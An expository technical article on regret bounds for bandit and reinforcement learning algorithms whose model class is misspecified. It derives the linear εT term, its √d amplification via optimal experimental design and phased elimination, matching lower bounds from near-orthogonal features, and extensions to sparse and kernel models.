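# Regret bounds under model misspecification: the linear term and the distance from the true environment

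## Regret, model classes and the linear term

A regret bound is a mathematical guarantee on how much reward an algorithm that learns by trial and error can lose, over a given number of decisions, compared with a decision-maker who knew the best way to act from the start. Researchers prove such bounds for idealised versions of problems like choosing a treatment, selecting an article to display or steering a robot. Most proofs assume that the learner has a set of candidate descriptions of its environment and that the true one is in the set. When it isn't, the set is misspecified. Many guarantees still hold in a weaker form. The learner may keep losing a fixed amount per decision, however long it learns, and that amount depends on how far the true environment is from the nearest candidate.

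### Bandits, episodes and regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one action from a fixed set and receives a noisy reward whose average depends only on that action. It doesn't see the rewards the other actions would have given. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who prescribes one treatment and never observes how the same patient would have responded to another.

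In a contextual bandit, the learner observes a context, such as a patient's medical history, before choosing an action, and the average reward depends on both. In reinforcement learning, unlike in a contextual bandit, the learner's actions also influence what it observes next. The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), in which each episode lasts H steps. At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action and collects a reward. The environment then moves to a new state, drawn from a distribution that depends only on the current step, state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state and step, and its value is its expected total reward per episode. When H = 1, the MDP reduces to a contextual bandit.

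Regret adds up the shortfall over all rounds or episodes:

Reg(T) = Σₜ (value of the best policy − value of the learner's policy in round t)

In a plain bandit, the best policy is the best action. Regret counts every loss, including those the learner accepts in order to explore. It is sublinear if the average loss per round, Reg(T)/T, tends to zero, whereas under linear regret this average does not vanish. Regret of order √T is sublinear, since a hundred times as many rounds bring only ten times as much regret. For a bandit with A actions, the UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm, which always plays the action with the highest plausible reward, has regret of order √(AT). Foster and Rakhlin show that no algorithm improves on that in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

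### Model classes and realizability

A bound of √(AT) is of little use when A is a million, since the learner would have to try every action. A model class is a set of reward functions, value functions or transition models that the learner can represent, and it lets the learner generalise from actions it has tried to actions it has not. In a linear bandit, each action has a vector x of d known features, and the class consists of the functions θ·x, one for each weight vector θ. The learner then estimates d numbers instead of A separate averages, and its regret is of order d√T, regardless of the number of actions.

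That figure depends on realizability, the assumption that the true reward function lies in the class. In reinforcement learning, this assumption has stronger and weaker versions. The class may contain the true MDP, or only its optimal value function (the future reward from each state and action under the best policy), or only an optimal policy. Each version implies the next, but the reverse implications fail in general.

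The choice of class goes together with the choice of method. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines model-based learning as estimating the transitions and rewards from data and then planning with the estimate. Model-free learning learns values or policies directly, which usually takes less memory. The distance from the truth is a distance between transition distributions for a model-based method, whereas for a model-free method it is a distance between value functions or a related quantity such as the inherent Bellman error, which measures how badly the class fits one step of backward planning.

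The usual measure of misspecification for bandits is the uniform error, which is the smallest ε for which some function f in the class satisfies |f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ ε at every action x, where f* is the true average reward. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, call this the most studied form of misspecification. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses the same worst-case measure for contextual bandits, over all pairs of context and action. In both settings, an error of zero means realizability.

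The assumption that ε = 0 is hard to defend for an agent that acts in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that an exact Markov description of the world would need an astronomically large state space, and that any class containing the exact physical law would be intractably large, because far more computation goes on in the world than the agent can perform. Their remedy is to let each model allow a set of outcome distributions for an action instead of one. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" (2024) is similar. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports it, the agent in many problems is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment and cannot represent the value or the best action for every state. The same work also considers the possibility that ever larger models trained on ever more tasks converge on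 the function that generates reality. This would make ε small, but a theorem that needs ε = 0 would still not apply.

The assumption also fails for more ordinary reasons. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) point out in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* that engineers often design features from domain knowledge without considering whether rewards are linear in them, and that even a little noise in the features makes the true rewards fall outside the linear class.

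### The two terms of the bound

Most bounds for misspecified classes have the same shape:

Reg(T) ≤ C√T + c·ε·T

Here C depends on the size or dimension of the class and, in reinforcement learning, on the episode length, while c is the amplification factor. Dividing by T gives the loss per round, C/√T + c·ε. The first term comes from learning from noisy rewards and shrinks as T grows. The second term does not depend on T, so more data does not reduce it. Reducing it requires a class closer to the truth or a method with a smaller c.

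In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) prove a bound of order d√T + εT√d, up to logarithmic factors, for linear bandits with any number of actions. So C = d and c = √d. The √d enters because the learner has to estimate its model from rewards that include the approximation error.

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a corresponding regret bound for MDPs of order √(d³H³T) + ζdHT, where T counts single steps. Here ζ is the total variation distance between the transition distributions and linear ones, meaning the largest difference in the probability the two assign to any event. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the bandit result to contexts that follow a Markov chain, and its bound again has both terms.

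C can be large even when ε is small. Foster and Rakhlin cite a lower bound by Weisz and colleagues for MDPs whose optimal value function is exactly linear, so that ε = 0. In the worst case, regret is still exponential in the smaller of the dimension and the episode length. The second term also does not always grow in proportion to the error. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) uses an objective that includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and the added term for bandits is of order T·ζ², where ζ is again a uniform error. For small errors, this is much smaller than a term proportional to ζ, but the paper measures regret on the penalised objective, so the two bounds are not directly comparable.

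### Two actions and one feature

An example shows why some linear loss is natural. Suppose two actions have a single feature, equal to 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The class predicts average rewards of θ and 2θ, with θ between 0 and 1/2. The true averages are 0.5 and 0.4. The nearest member of the class has θ = 0.3, so it predicts 0.3 and 0.6. It misses by 0.2 on each action, so ε = 0.2.

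The first action is better, but no θ in the class ranks it first. A learner that acts on its fitted model plays the second action, observes rewards that average 0.4, estimates θ = 0.2 and predicts 0.2 for the first action. These observations fit the model, yet the learner loses 0.1 in every round. Occasionally trying the first action would not help, because any mixture of these rewards leads to a positive fitted θ, and every positive θ ranks the second action first. Ghosh and colleagues prove a similar result for OFUL, a standard linear bandit algorithm that plays the action with the highest plausible reward. They show that some problem with the same two feature values, 1 and 2, makes OFUL's expected regret grow in proportion to T.

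If a model is within ε of the truth everywhere, the action it rates highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the model can underrate the best action by at most ε and overrate its top-rated action by at most ε. In the example, this bound is 0.4 per round, and the learner loses 0.1. This argument assumes the learner already has the nearest model. A learner that must find a model from its own data can do worse, because of amplification.

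Poor exploration can also cause linear regret, even without misspecification. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A learner that tries each action once and then always plays the one with the higher average reward gets stuck on the first action with probability 1/4, and its expected regret from then on is 1/4 per round. More exploration would fix this, but it would not help a learner whose model class excludes the right answer.

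Regret also depends on the benchmark. Some work on contextual bandits drops realizability and compares the learner only with the best policy in a given policy class. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) calls this setting agnostic and contrasts it with the realizable setting, where the learner is compared with the best policy of all. If the policy class in the two-action problem contains only "play the second action", the learner has zero agnostic regret but still loses 0.1 of reward per round relative to the best policy of all. The bounds with a linear term keep this stricter comparison, which is why they need the linear term.

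With two actions, the learner can easily avoid linear regret by ignoring the feature and keeping a separate average for each action. Regret then grows like √T again, but under this method it also increases with the number of actions.

### A recommender with fifty features

Consider a recommender that shows one of a million items in each round. Every item has d = 50 features, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best linear function of the features misses the true average reward by at most ε = 0.01 on every item. With constants and logarithms ignored, the bound d√T + ε√d·T gives these limits on the average loss per round:

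| Rounds T | Learning cost, d/√T | Permanent loss, ε√d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 500,000 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 50,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With d = 50, an approximation error of ε = 0.01 becomes a permanent loss of about 0.07 per round. The two terms are equal when d√T = ε√d·T, which gives T = d/ε² = 50/0.0001 = 500,000. In the general form, the crossover is at T = (C/(cε))². More data lowers the per-round bound until T is well past the crossover, when only better features help. Halving ε to 0.005 halves the permanent loss and moves the crossover to two million rounds.

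The bound also becomes uninformative at any T once ε√d reaches 1, because regret cannot exceed 1 per round when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 50 features, that happens at ε = 1/√50, or about 0.14.

Without the imperfect features, the recommender would fall back on a bound of √(AT), which is 1,000√T for a million items. That bound is vacuous for the first million rounds, but it has no linear term, so it drops below the linear bound at about 180 million rounds. Until then, the features give the better guarantee despite their error.

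### An upper limit on the loss

These figures are upper bounds that hold for every environment within ε of the class, including the worst one, so they do not predict the regret in any particular environment. A linear term in the bound therefore does not prove that the algorithm suffers linear regret.

Swapping the rewards in the two-action example illustrates this. The first action now has a mean reward of 0.4 and the second 0.5. The nearest member of the class is still θ = 0.3, with an error of 0.1, so a bound of the general form still allows a loss proportional to that error in every round. But for every positive θ, the predicted reward is higher for the second action, which is now the better one. A learner that follows its model therefore has no linear regret, because the error changes the predicted rewards but not the action it chooses.

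Liu and colleagues prove that LinUCB, the linear version of the UCB algorithm, still has regret of order √T when the approximation error at each action is at most a small fraction of that action's suboptimality gap, which is how far its expected reward falls below the best action's. They also note that in practice learners often reach very strong policies even when their reward estimates are far from correct.

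Showing that a linear loss is unavoidable requires a lower bound, which proves that every algorithm loses at least a certain amount in some environment. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites a lower bound of order εT by Bogunovic and Krause for uniform error. This bound also concerns the worst environment at a given distance from the class, and a particular recommender with ε = 0.01 may face a much easier environment.

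## Deriving the bound for a linear bandit

The √d in the linear bandit bound appears even when rewards are noiseless, because the learner must predict the rewards of many actions from measurements of a few. Lattimore and colleagues therefore start with the noiseless problem. They prove that a careful choice of measurements keeps the prediction error to about ε√d for every action, before adding noise and analyzing regret. They assume a fixed set of A actions whose feature vectors are distinct and span all d dimensions.

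### Least squares with a deviation

For an action with features x, the average reward splits into a linear part and a deviation:

μ(x) = θ·x + Δ(x), with |Δ(x)| ≤ ε

Here θ is the weight vector of the linear function closest to the true reward function. The learner knows neither θ nor Δ. Unlike noise, which changes from round to round, the deviation Δ(x) is the same every time the learner plays x, so averaging cannot remove it.

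Least squares estimates θ by choosing the weights that make the sum of squared differences between predictions and observations as small as possible. Suppose the learner gives each action x a share ρ(x) of its measurements, with the shares adding up to 1. Without noise, the estimate is

θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σₓ ρ(x) μ(x) x, where G = Σₓ ρ(x) x xᵀ

The d × d matrix G records how much measurement each direction of feature space receives. For any action z, the number zᵀG⁻¹z is small if the measured actions cover the direction of z well and large if they barely cover it. With noisy rewards, the variance of the prediction at z is proportional to this number.

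### Choosing which actions to measure

The earlier problem with two actions shows why it matters which action the learner measures. The actions have feature values 1 and 2 and true averages 0.5 and 0.4. A learner that measures only the first action estimates θ̂ = 0.5 and predicts 1.0 for the second, an error of 0.6. A learner that measures only the second estimates θ̂ = 0.2 and predicts 0.2 for the first, an error of 0.3. The first learner's error is twice as large because its prediction multiplies the error in θ̂ by the second action's feature value of 2.

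Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that chooses measurements before any data arrive. A G-optimal design is a set of shares ρ that minimises

g(ρ) = max over z of zᵀG⁻¹z

so that the worst-covered action is covered as well as possible. No design brings g below d. The average of xᵀG⁻¹x over the design's own shares is the trace of G⁻¹G, the d × d identity matrix, so it always equals d, and the maximum over all actions cannot be lower than this average. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem of 1960 states that some design reaches g = d exactly and measures at most d(d+1)/2 different actions. The measured actions form the core set. Geometrically, they lie on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid that is centred at the origin and contains every feature vector.

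Lattimore and colleagues use a slightly worse design, with g ≤ 2d, and a smaller core set of at most 4d log log d + 16 actions. For the recommender with 50 features and a million items, that means about 289 items instead of up to 1,275. The design depends only on the features, so the learner can compute it before seeing any reward. Frank-Wolfe, a standard optimisation method, takes on the order of A·d²·log log d operations, or a few billion for the recommender, and must read the features of every action.

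### Where √d enters

Take any action z, measured or not. Substitute μ(x) = θ·x + Δ(x) into the formula for θ̂. The linear part gives back θ exactly, and only the deviations remain:

(1) z·(θ̂ − θ) = Σₓ ρ(x) Δ(x) zᵀG⁻¹x

The factor zᵀG⁻¹x is the influence of a measurement at x on the prediction at z. The next line uses Hölder's inequality to take the unknown deviations out of the sum. In the form needed here, a sum of products is at most the largest absolute value among the first factors times the sum of the absolute values of the second. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Bandit Algorithms*, state the general version for vectors. The result is

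(2) |z·(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ ε Σₓ ρ(x) |zᵀG⁻¹x|

This step assumes the worst case, in which every measured deviation has the full size ε and they all shift the prediction at z in the same direction.

Jensen's inequality then replaces absolute values with squares. Applied to the function x², it means that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove it with a picture, in which the average of several points on a convex curve lies on or above the curve. The shares ρ(x) add up to 1, so the sum in (2) is an average, and

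(3) Σₓ ρ(x) |zᵀG⁻¹x| ≤ √( Σₓ ρ(x) (zᵀG⁻¹x)² )

The sum of squares has a simple value. Each square equals zᵀG⁻¹ x xᵀ G⁻¹z, and adding these up with their shares turns the middle part into G, which cancels one G⁻¹:

(4) Σₓ ρ(x) (zᵀG⁻¹x)² = zᵀG⁻¹z ≤ g(ρ) ≤ 2d

The factor √d enters here. Even the best design leaves some action with zᵀG⁻¹z of at least d, and line (3) takes the square root. So the prediction z·θ̂ is within ε√(2d) of the linear part z·θ. The true reward can differ from the linear part by another ε, which gives

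|z·θ̂ − μ(z)| ≤ ε + ε√(2d) at every action z

An exact Kiefer-Wolfowitz design would give √d in place of √(2d).

An error of this size can occur. Suppose there are 50 features. Each of the first 50 actions has a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and a 51st action has all 50 features equal to 1/√50. The optimal design divides the measurements equally among the first 50 actions and never measures the last. If each measured reward lies 0.01 above the nearest linear function, every estimated weight is 0.01 too high. The prediction for the last action is then 50 × 0.01/√50 ≈ 0.07 above that function. If the action's true reward lies 0.01 below the function, the total error is 0.08, about eight times ε. Measuring the 51st action would reveal the error, but a learner cannot measure every action when there are a million.

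The factor comes from requiring accuracy at every action. When actions are weighted by their shares in the design, the average squared difference between z·θ̂ and z·θ is at most ε², which does not depend on d. Supervised learning uses this kind of average because the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Lattimore and colleagues give the expected squared error in that setting as order d/N + ε² for N training examples. A bandit learner cannot rely on the average because it then plays the action with the highest predicted reward, which favours actions whose rewards the model overestimates.

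Some feature sets allow a smaller factor. For a budget of q queries, the paper considers the ratio of a linear function's largest absolute value over all actions to its largest absolute value on the q queried actions. It defines λ_q as the maximum of this ratio over all linear functions, when the learner chooses the q actions to minimize that maximum. If a learner queries those actions and fits their rewards to within ε, its estimate of any action's reward is off by at most ε(1 + 2λ_q).

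### The guarantee without noise

In the noiseless problem, the learner queries each core action once, computes θ̂ and selects the action with the highest prediction. The argument that limited the loss to 2ε for the nearest model applies again, now with prediction errors of up to ε(1 + √(2d)). The selected action is therefore at most

2ε(1 + √(2d))

worse than the best one, after at most 4d log log d + 16 queries. In the recommender, √(2d) = 10, so the guarantee is 0.02 × 11 = 0.22 after about 289 queries out of a possible million. The exact design would give 0.16 after at most 1,275 queries. With the nearest linear function, the limit would be 0.02. Extra queries do not reliably close this gap, because for some feature sets an error close to ε requires a number of queries exponential in d.

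Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, instead use the eluder dimension. This is roughly the number of actions a learner can try in sequence, each with a reward that the earlier results do not yet determine to a chosen accuracy. Lattimore and colleagues note that this approach could also give a regret bound like theirs, provided the chosen accuracy stays fixed as the number of rounds grows. It has to stay fixed because predictions never become arbitrarily accurate under misspecification.

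### Phased elimination

Measurement errors of at most β raise the bound to ε + (ε + β)√(2d), as if they were extra misspecification. Random noise is easier to handle because it averages out over repeated plays. The analysis assumes noise that is 1-subgaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. Regret also counts what the learner loses while measuring, so the learner should stop playing actions that look bad. The phased elimination algorithm does this as follows:

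1. Make all actions active and set m to 4d log log d + 16, rounded up.
2. Compute a near-optimal design ρ for the active actions.
3. Play each core action x mρ(x) times, rounded up.
4. Fit θ̂ by least squares to the rewards from this phase only.
5. Drop every action whose prediction is more than 2w below the highest prediction, where w = √((4d/m)·log(1/α)).
6. Double m and return to step 2.

The parameter α controls the probability that noise misleads the learner, and the proof sets it to 1/(AT). If the active actions no longer span all d dimensions, the learner works in the subspace they span.

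Rounding up adds at most one play per core action, so a phase lasts at most 2m rounds. Lines (1) to (4) then limit the effect of the deviations to 2ε√d, and a standard concentration inequality limits the effect of noise to w. With high probability, every active action z satisfies

|z·(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ 2ε√d + w

Doubling m shrinks w by a factor of √2 but leaves 2ε√d unchanged.

An action survives the phase only if its prediction is within 2w of the highest. Since each prediction may be off by 2ε√d + w, a survivor's true reward is at most 4w + 4ε√d + 2ε below that of the best active action. For the recommender, the last two terms add up to 0.30. With five million planned rounds, m starts at 289, and the whole expression first falls below 1 in the eleventh phase, after at least 590,000 rounds. Until then, the proof does not guarantee that the algorithm removes even the worst items. In practice it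 may remove them much earlier, partly because rewards between 0 and 1 are less noisy than the analysis assumes.

### Adding up the regret

The regret in a phase is at most its number of rounds times the largest loss among the active actions. The noise part of that loss is of order √(d·log(1/α)/m), so over about m rounds it contributes about √(dm·log(1/α)). This contribution grows by a factor of √2 from each phase to the next, so the last phases dominate the sum and the total is of order √(dT log(AT)). The deviations cost another ε√d or so in every round. When average rewards differ by at most 1, Lattimore and colleagues obtain

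Reg(T) ≤ C [ √(dT log(AT)) + ε√d·T·log T ]

where C is a universal constant. The paper writes n for T and k for A.

The extra log T arises because the algorithm can drop the best action. Its threshold 2w does not include ε, so once noise is small, the model's systematic error can exceed the threshold. In the two-action problem, a learner that has measured only the second action predicts a difference of 0.2 between the two, so it drops the first, the better action, as soon as 2w falls below 0.2. The proof guarantees only that some surviving action is at most 4ε√d + 2ε worse than the one removed. The next phase can then drop the best remaining action in the same way. There are about log₂T phases, so the possible losses add up to order ε√d·log T per round.

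With the proof's constants, this allowance is 0.30 per phase in the recommender, so four mistakes of that size would together exceed the full range of rewards. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how the loss scales with ε, d and T than for predicting its size. The earlier figure of 0.07 per round left out the constants and the logarithm.

A learner that knows ε can remove the logarithm by raising the threshold by about 4ε√d, so that with high probability the best action is never eliminated. The bound above holds even if ε is unknown, because the design, the phase lengths and the threshold do not depend on it. The algorithm needs T and A only to set α. The remaining factor √d is unavoidable in the worst case, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) cites the matching lower bound of order ε√d·T from the same paper.

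The error in each phase depends only on the deviations of actions that are still active. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) reuses the algorithm with the same kind of design and replaces ε in the phase bound with the largest deviation among those actions. The regret per round due to misspecification can therefore fall over time if the actions with the largest deviations are bad ones that the learner removes early.

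### Infinitely many actions

The log A in the bound comes from requiring the noise estimate to hold at all A actions at once. For an infinite set, the proof can use a finite grid of feature vectors so fine that every action has a close neighbour in it. The grid needs a number of points exponential in d, so its logarithm is about d log T, and the bound becomes

Reg(T) ≤ C [ d√(T log T) + ε√d·T·log T ]

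With an infinite action set, the linear term is the same as before, because lines (1) to (4) do not depend on the number of actions. The regret from learning can be much higher. For the recommender over five million rounds, with constants ignored, √(dT log(AT)) is 0.017 per round and d√(T log T) is 0.088. The finite-action bound is smaller here because log(AT) is about 29, while d log T is about 770. An infinite set also makes the design harder to compute, since the standard method examines every action.

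### Action sets that change

This proof does not cover a news site that offers different articles every hour. The learner may be unable to play a core action the required number of times, because the site may withdraw it partway through a phase. Line (4) also fails, since g(ρ) bounds zᵀG⁻¹z only for the actions for which the design was computed. A new article's features may point in a direction that the learner has hardly measured, and then there is no useful bound on its prediction error. Eliminating actions is also pointless if they would not have been offered again anyway.

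Part of the approach still works if each round's action set is drawn independently from one distribution, because past sets then resemble future ones. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) combines elimination with G-optimal design in this setting for exactly linear rewards. Its regret bound is a factor of √d above the best possible, which the paper removes with a more elaborate design. For sets that change arbitrarily, Lattimore and colleagues use a version of LinUCB with a larger exploration bonus, which the learner can compute only if it knows ε.

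## How small the linear term can be

No choice of measurements or algorithm removes the factor √d for every set of features. The argument behind this limit comes from reinforcement learning. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved that even when a learner's features approximate the value functions well, it may need a number of episodes exponential in the episode length to find a good policy.

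### A reward hidden in a tree

Du and colleagues study episodes of H steps with a total reward between 0 and 1. The learner has d features for each state-action pair. For every policy, some linear function of these features predicts the policy's future reward to within ε at every state and action. This assumption is strong because it covers all policies, not only the best one. The environment has no randomness, and the learner knows all the transitions but not the rewards.

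The hard environment is a binary tree. At each step the learner goes left or right, until it reaches one of the 2^(H−1) states in the last level. One of these gives a reward of 1, and every other reward in the tree is 0. A learner that wants a policy within 1/2 of the best has to find that one state. Any algorithm that succeeds with probability 0.9 needs a number of episodes of at least the order of

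min{ |S|, 2^H, exp(dε²/16) }

where |S| is the number of states. The count is exponential in H once ε is at least of order √(H/d). With H = 20 and ε = 0.1, this takes about 22,000 features. The paper treats such numbers as realistic, since features often come from the last layer of a large neural network. With 50 features and ε = 0.01, exp(dε²/16) is about 1 and the bound is empty.

The number of episodes needed rises abruptly when features go from exact to approximate. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that a polynomial number is enough in deterministic environments whose optimal value function is exactly linear. For learners that search directly among linear policies, Du and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound even when the optimal policy is exactly linear.

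### The same problem as a bandit

Because the learner knows the transitions, choosing a path through the tree amounts to choosing a final state. The tree is therefore a bandit with one action per final state. Lattimore and colleagues give the argument in this form, with queries that reveal an action's average reward without noise:

1. Take A vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, such that the inner product of any two lies between −ε and ε. Such vectors exist whenever d ≥ 8 log A/ε². Use them as the actions' features.
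2. Pick one action a* in secret and give it a reward of 1. Give all other actions 0.
3. Set θ = a*. This linear function predicts a*·a* = 1 for the hidden action and a*·b, which is at most ε in size, for any other action b. The rewards are therefore within ε of linear.
4. Let the learner query actions. The features are the same wherever the reward is, and every wrong action returns 0. The learner can only try the actions one after another, which takes about (A+1)/2 queries on average.

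The first step is possible because, although only d vectors can be exactly orthogonal in d dimensions, many more can be nearly orthogonal. Suppose each feature is independently 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. The inner product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, so its typical size is 1/√d, and it exceeds ε in size with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/2). There are fewer than A²/2 pairs among A vectors, so if A² is below exp(dε²/2), then with positive probability no pair exceeds ε, and a suitable set exists. For fixed ε, the possible number of actions therefore grows exponentially with d.

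For a million actions and ε = 0.1, the condition in step 1 requires 11,053 features. The learner then needs about 500,000 queries to find the only reward, even though a linear function of its features is correct to within 0.1 everywhere. Such features are not rare. Du and colleagues note that almost any random features make their tree hard.

### How the cost depends on the target

A smaller hidden reward is easier to hide. If the hidden action pays δ instead of 1, the matching linear function is θ = δa*, and the inner products only need to stay below ε/δ. From this Lattimore and colleagues derive that, for every δ > ε, some feature set forces the learner to make at least

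½ · exp( ((d−1)/8) · (ε/δ)² )

queries to find an action less than δ worse than the best. The formula gives these minimum numbers of queries:

| Target δ | d = 50 | d = 200 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| just above ε | 229 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁵⁴ |
| 2ε | 2 | 251 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 3ε | 1 | 8 | 530,000 |
| 5ε | 1 | 1 | 74 |

The exponent is roughly one eighth of the square of ε√d/δ, so the bound is large only for targets δ several times smaller than ε√d. With 50 features, ε√d is about 7ε, so the range of such targets is narrow. With 1,000 features, ε√d is about 32ε, but the bound at δ = 5ε is still lower than the roughly 500 queries needed to find one reward among 1,000 actions with orthogonal features, which is an exactly linear problem.

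These figures are minimums, and the constant 8 is loose. The coin-flip calculation allows an exponent twice as large, which increases 229 to about 134,000 and 74 to about 11,000, but it still gives only 6 at δ = 10ε and d = 1,000. By contrast, the optimal design for 1,000 features guarantees a loss below about 91ε after about 7,750 queries, regardless of the number of actions.

### From queries to regret

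The same construction limits regret. Lattimore and colleagues give the hidden action the largest reward that near-orthogonal features can conceal, which is ε√((d−1)/(8 log A)). The learner loses this amount in every round until it finds the action. For some feature set, every algorithm therefore faces an environment in which

Reg(T) ≥ ε · min(T, (A−1)/2) · √((d−1)/(8 log A))

This lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors when the number of actions is comparable to the number of rounds. It stops growing after (A−1)/2 rounds, because by then the learner could have tried a large share of the actions. So it does not rule out sublinear regret for a fixed set of actions over a very long run, and a learner that keeps a separate average for each action achieves sublinear regret in that setting.

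The logarithm also matters in practice. For a million actions, 8 log A is about 110, so the amplification factor in the lower bound is only about √d/10. With 1,000 features, that factor is 3, compared with 32 in the upper bound, ignoring constants. With the recommender's 50 features, it is 0.67, but a simpler argument gives a larger lower bound. If the linear function is 0 everywhere, any single item can have a reward of ε without violating the error limit, whatever the features are. The learner then loses ε per round until it finds that item. In the worst case, the recommender's unavoidable loss is therefore at least 0.01 per round for the first 500,000 rounds, while the upper bound is 0.07, ignoring constants and logarithms.

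### Accurate but uninformative features

Van Roy and Dong object to the idea that the features in these examples are good. Someone can choose them without knowing where the reward is, so they contain no information about it. They are accurate only because, with enough dimensions, some linear function comes within ε of each possible reward function. The construction works when

ε√d ≥ √(8 ln A)

When ε√d is small, the picture reverses. Van Roy and Dong analyse a learner that always tries the action on which the remaining plausible weight vectors disagree most. After at most 3d·log(1 + 1/(dε²)) trials, it identifies an action whose loss is no more than

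2ε( 1 + √(3d·log(1 + 1/(dε²))) )

This loss is below 1/4 if ε√d ≤ 1/100. With few features, the error can be this small only if the features depend on the true reward function, which makes them informative.

Both results are correct, and they apply to different combinations of ε and d. Du and colleagues cite the two replies as evidence that their bound depends on ε and d in the right way. A set of features therefore has to be judged by its error and its size together. An error of 0.1 means little by itself, because 11,053 random features achieve it for any single reward hidden among a million actions. An error of 0.01 with 50 features is much better evidence. For the recommender, ε√d is 0.07, far below the 10.5 at which the hard example becomes possible. But it is still above 1/100, and the full formula guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.58 after about 800 trials, which is weaker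 than the guarantee from the optimal design.

More actions make it harder for uninformative features to look accurate, because the threshold √(8 ln A) rises with the number of actions A. The condition for the upper bound does not depend on A. Some values of ε and d satisfy neither condition, and the range of such values widens as A grows.

### Why supervised learning avoids the factor

The average squared error used in supervised learning avoids the amplification, but it can be tiny even when the model is useless to a bandit algorithm for finding the reward. In the hidden-action problem, a model that predicts 0 for all of a million equally likely actions has an average squared error of only one in a million.

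A bandit learner's errors affect which actions it plays, and so where it needs to be accurate. Du and colleagues describe the difficulty as a distribution mismatch, in which the learner does not know on which distribution it should make its error small. Their assumptions would allow efficient learning if that distribution were fixed in advance.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) isolates this effect in ordinary regression. Suppose one candidate function is off by 0.01 everywhere, and a second is exact on 99% of the training cases but off by just under 0.1 on the remaining 1%. The second has a slightly smaller average squared error, so least squares selects it, even with unlimited data. If all later cases come from that 1%, the second candidate's squared error is about 100 times that of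 the first. In general, least squares can multiply ε² by the density ratio, the largest factor by which any case becomes more common after training.

The remedy is to compare two candidates only on cases where their predictions differ by at least about 3ε, so that small improvements elsewhere don't count in the second candidate's favor. The resulting squared error is of order ε², whatever the density ratio. This does not contradict the lower bound for bandits, because the method still needs data in proportion to the density ratio. That ratio is a million for a learner that samples a million actions uniformly and then has to be right about one of them.

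### Whether sparsity helps

Often only a few features matter. If only s of the d weights are nonzero, √s might replace √d in the linear term. Lattimore and colleagues were only modestly optimistic about this improvement, because sparsity helps little even when rewards are exactly linear. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) shows that sparsity can reduce the error, but that doing so takes many queries.

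The first algorithm lists candidate models by pairing every choice of s features with a fine grid of possible weights. It repeatedly queries an action on which two candidates clearly disagree and discards at least one of the two. When no clear disagreements are left, the remaining candidates' predictions are within 4ε of the truth at every action. The number of queries is of order (1/ε)^s · (d choose s). This is polynomial in d for fixed s, but with d = 50, s = 3 and ε = 0.01 it is about 20 billion, far more than the number of items in a million-item catalogue.

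A second algorithm replaces the grid with an optimal design for each choice of s features. It needs on the order of s·log s·(d choose s) queries and reaches an error of order ε√s. With the proof's constants and s = 3, the recommender would find an item within 0.21 of the best after up to 370,000 queries, which is hardly better than the 0.22 that the ordinary design guarantees after 289 queries. With more irrelevant features, the advantage in error grows, but so does the number of subsets to examine.

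Some of these queries are unavoidable. Dong and Yang adapt the hidden-action argument to sparse vectors and show that reaching a target of Δ can require exp(c·sε/Δ) queries, for some constant c, if Δ is not too large compared with εd/s. Even a target of ε√s can therefore take a number of queries exponential in √s.

The paper also states that, under certain conditions, an error of order sε can be achieved with a number of queries polynomial in s/ε. This claim is doubtful. The method first compresses the features into fewer dimensions, which adds an approximation error. Least squares amplifies both this error and ε, but the proof accounts only for the amplification of ε. The underlying theorem also does not use sparsity, and for small ε it would imply that the hidden action can be found in far fewer than (A+1)/2 queries, which is impossible.

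### Models that confine errors

The lower bounds concern the worst feature set, and the linear term can be much smaller for some common model classes. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) studies rewards that vary over a continuous space, such as the settings of a machine. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, replaces the feature vector. The model then has infinitely many features, and d is replaced by the information gain γ, which measures how much T observations can reveal about the reward function. An earlier bound by Bogunovic and Krause has a linear term of order √γ·εT. For some kernels γ grows almost as fast as T, so the bound is useful only if ε is below about 1/√T.

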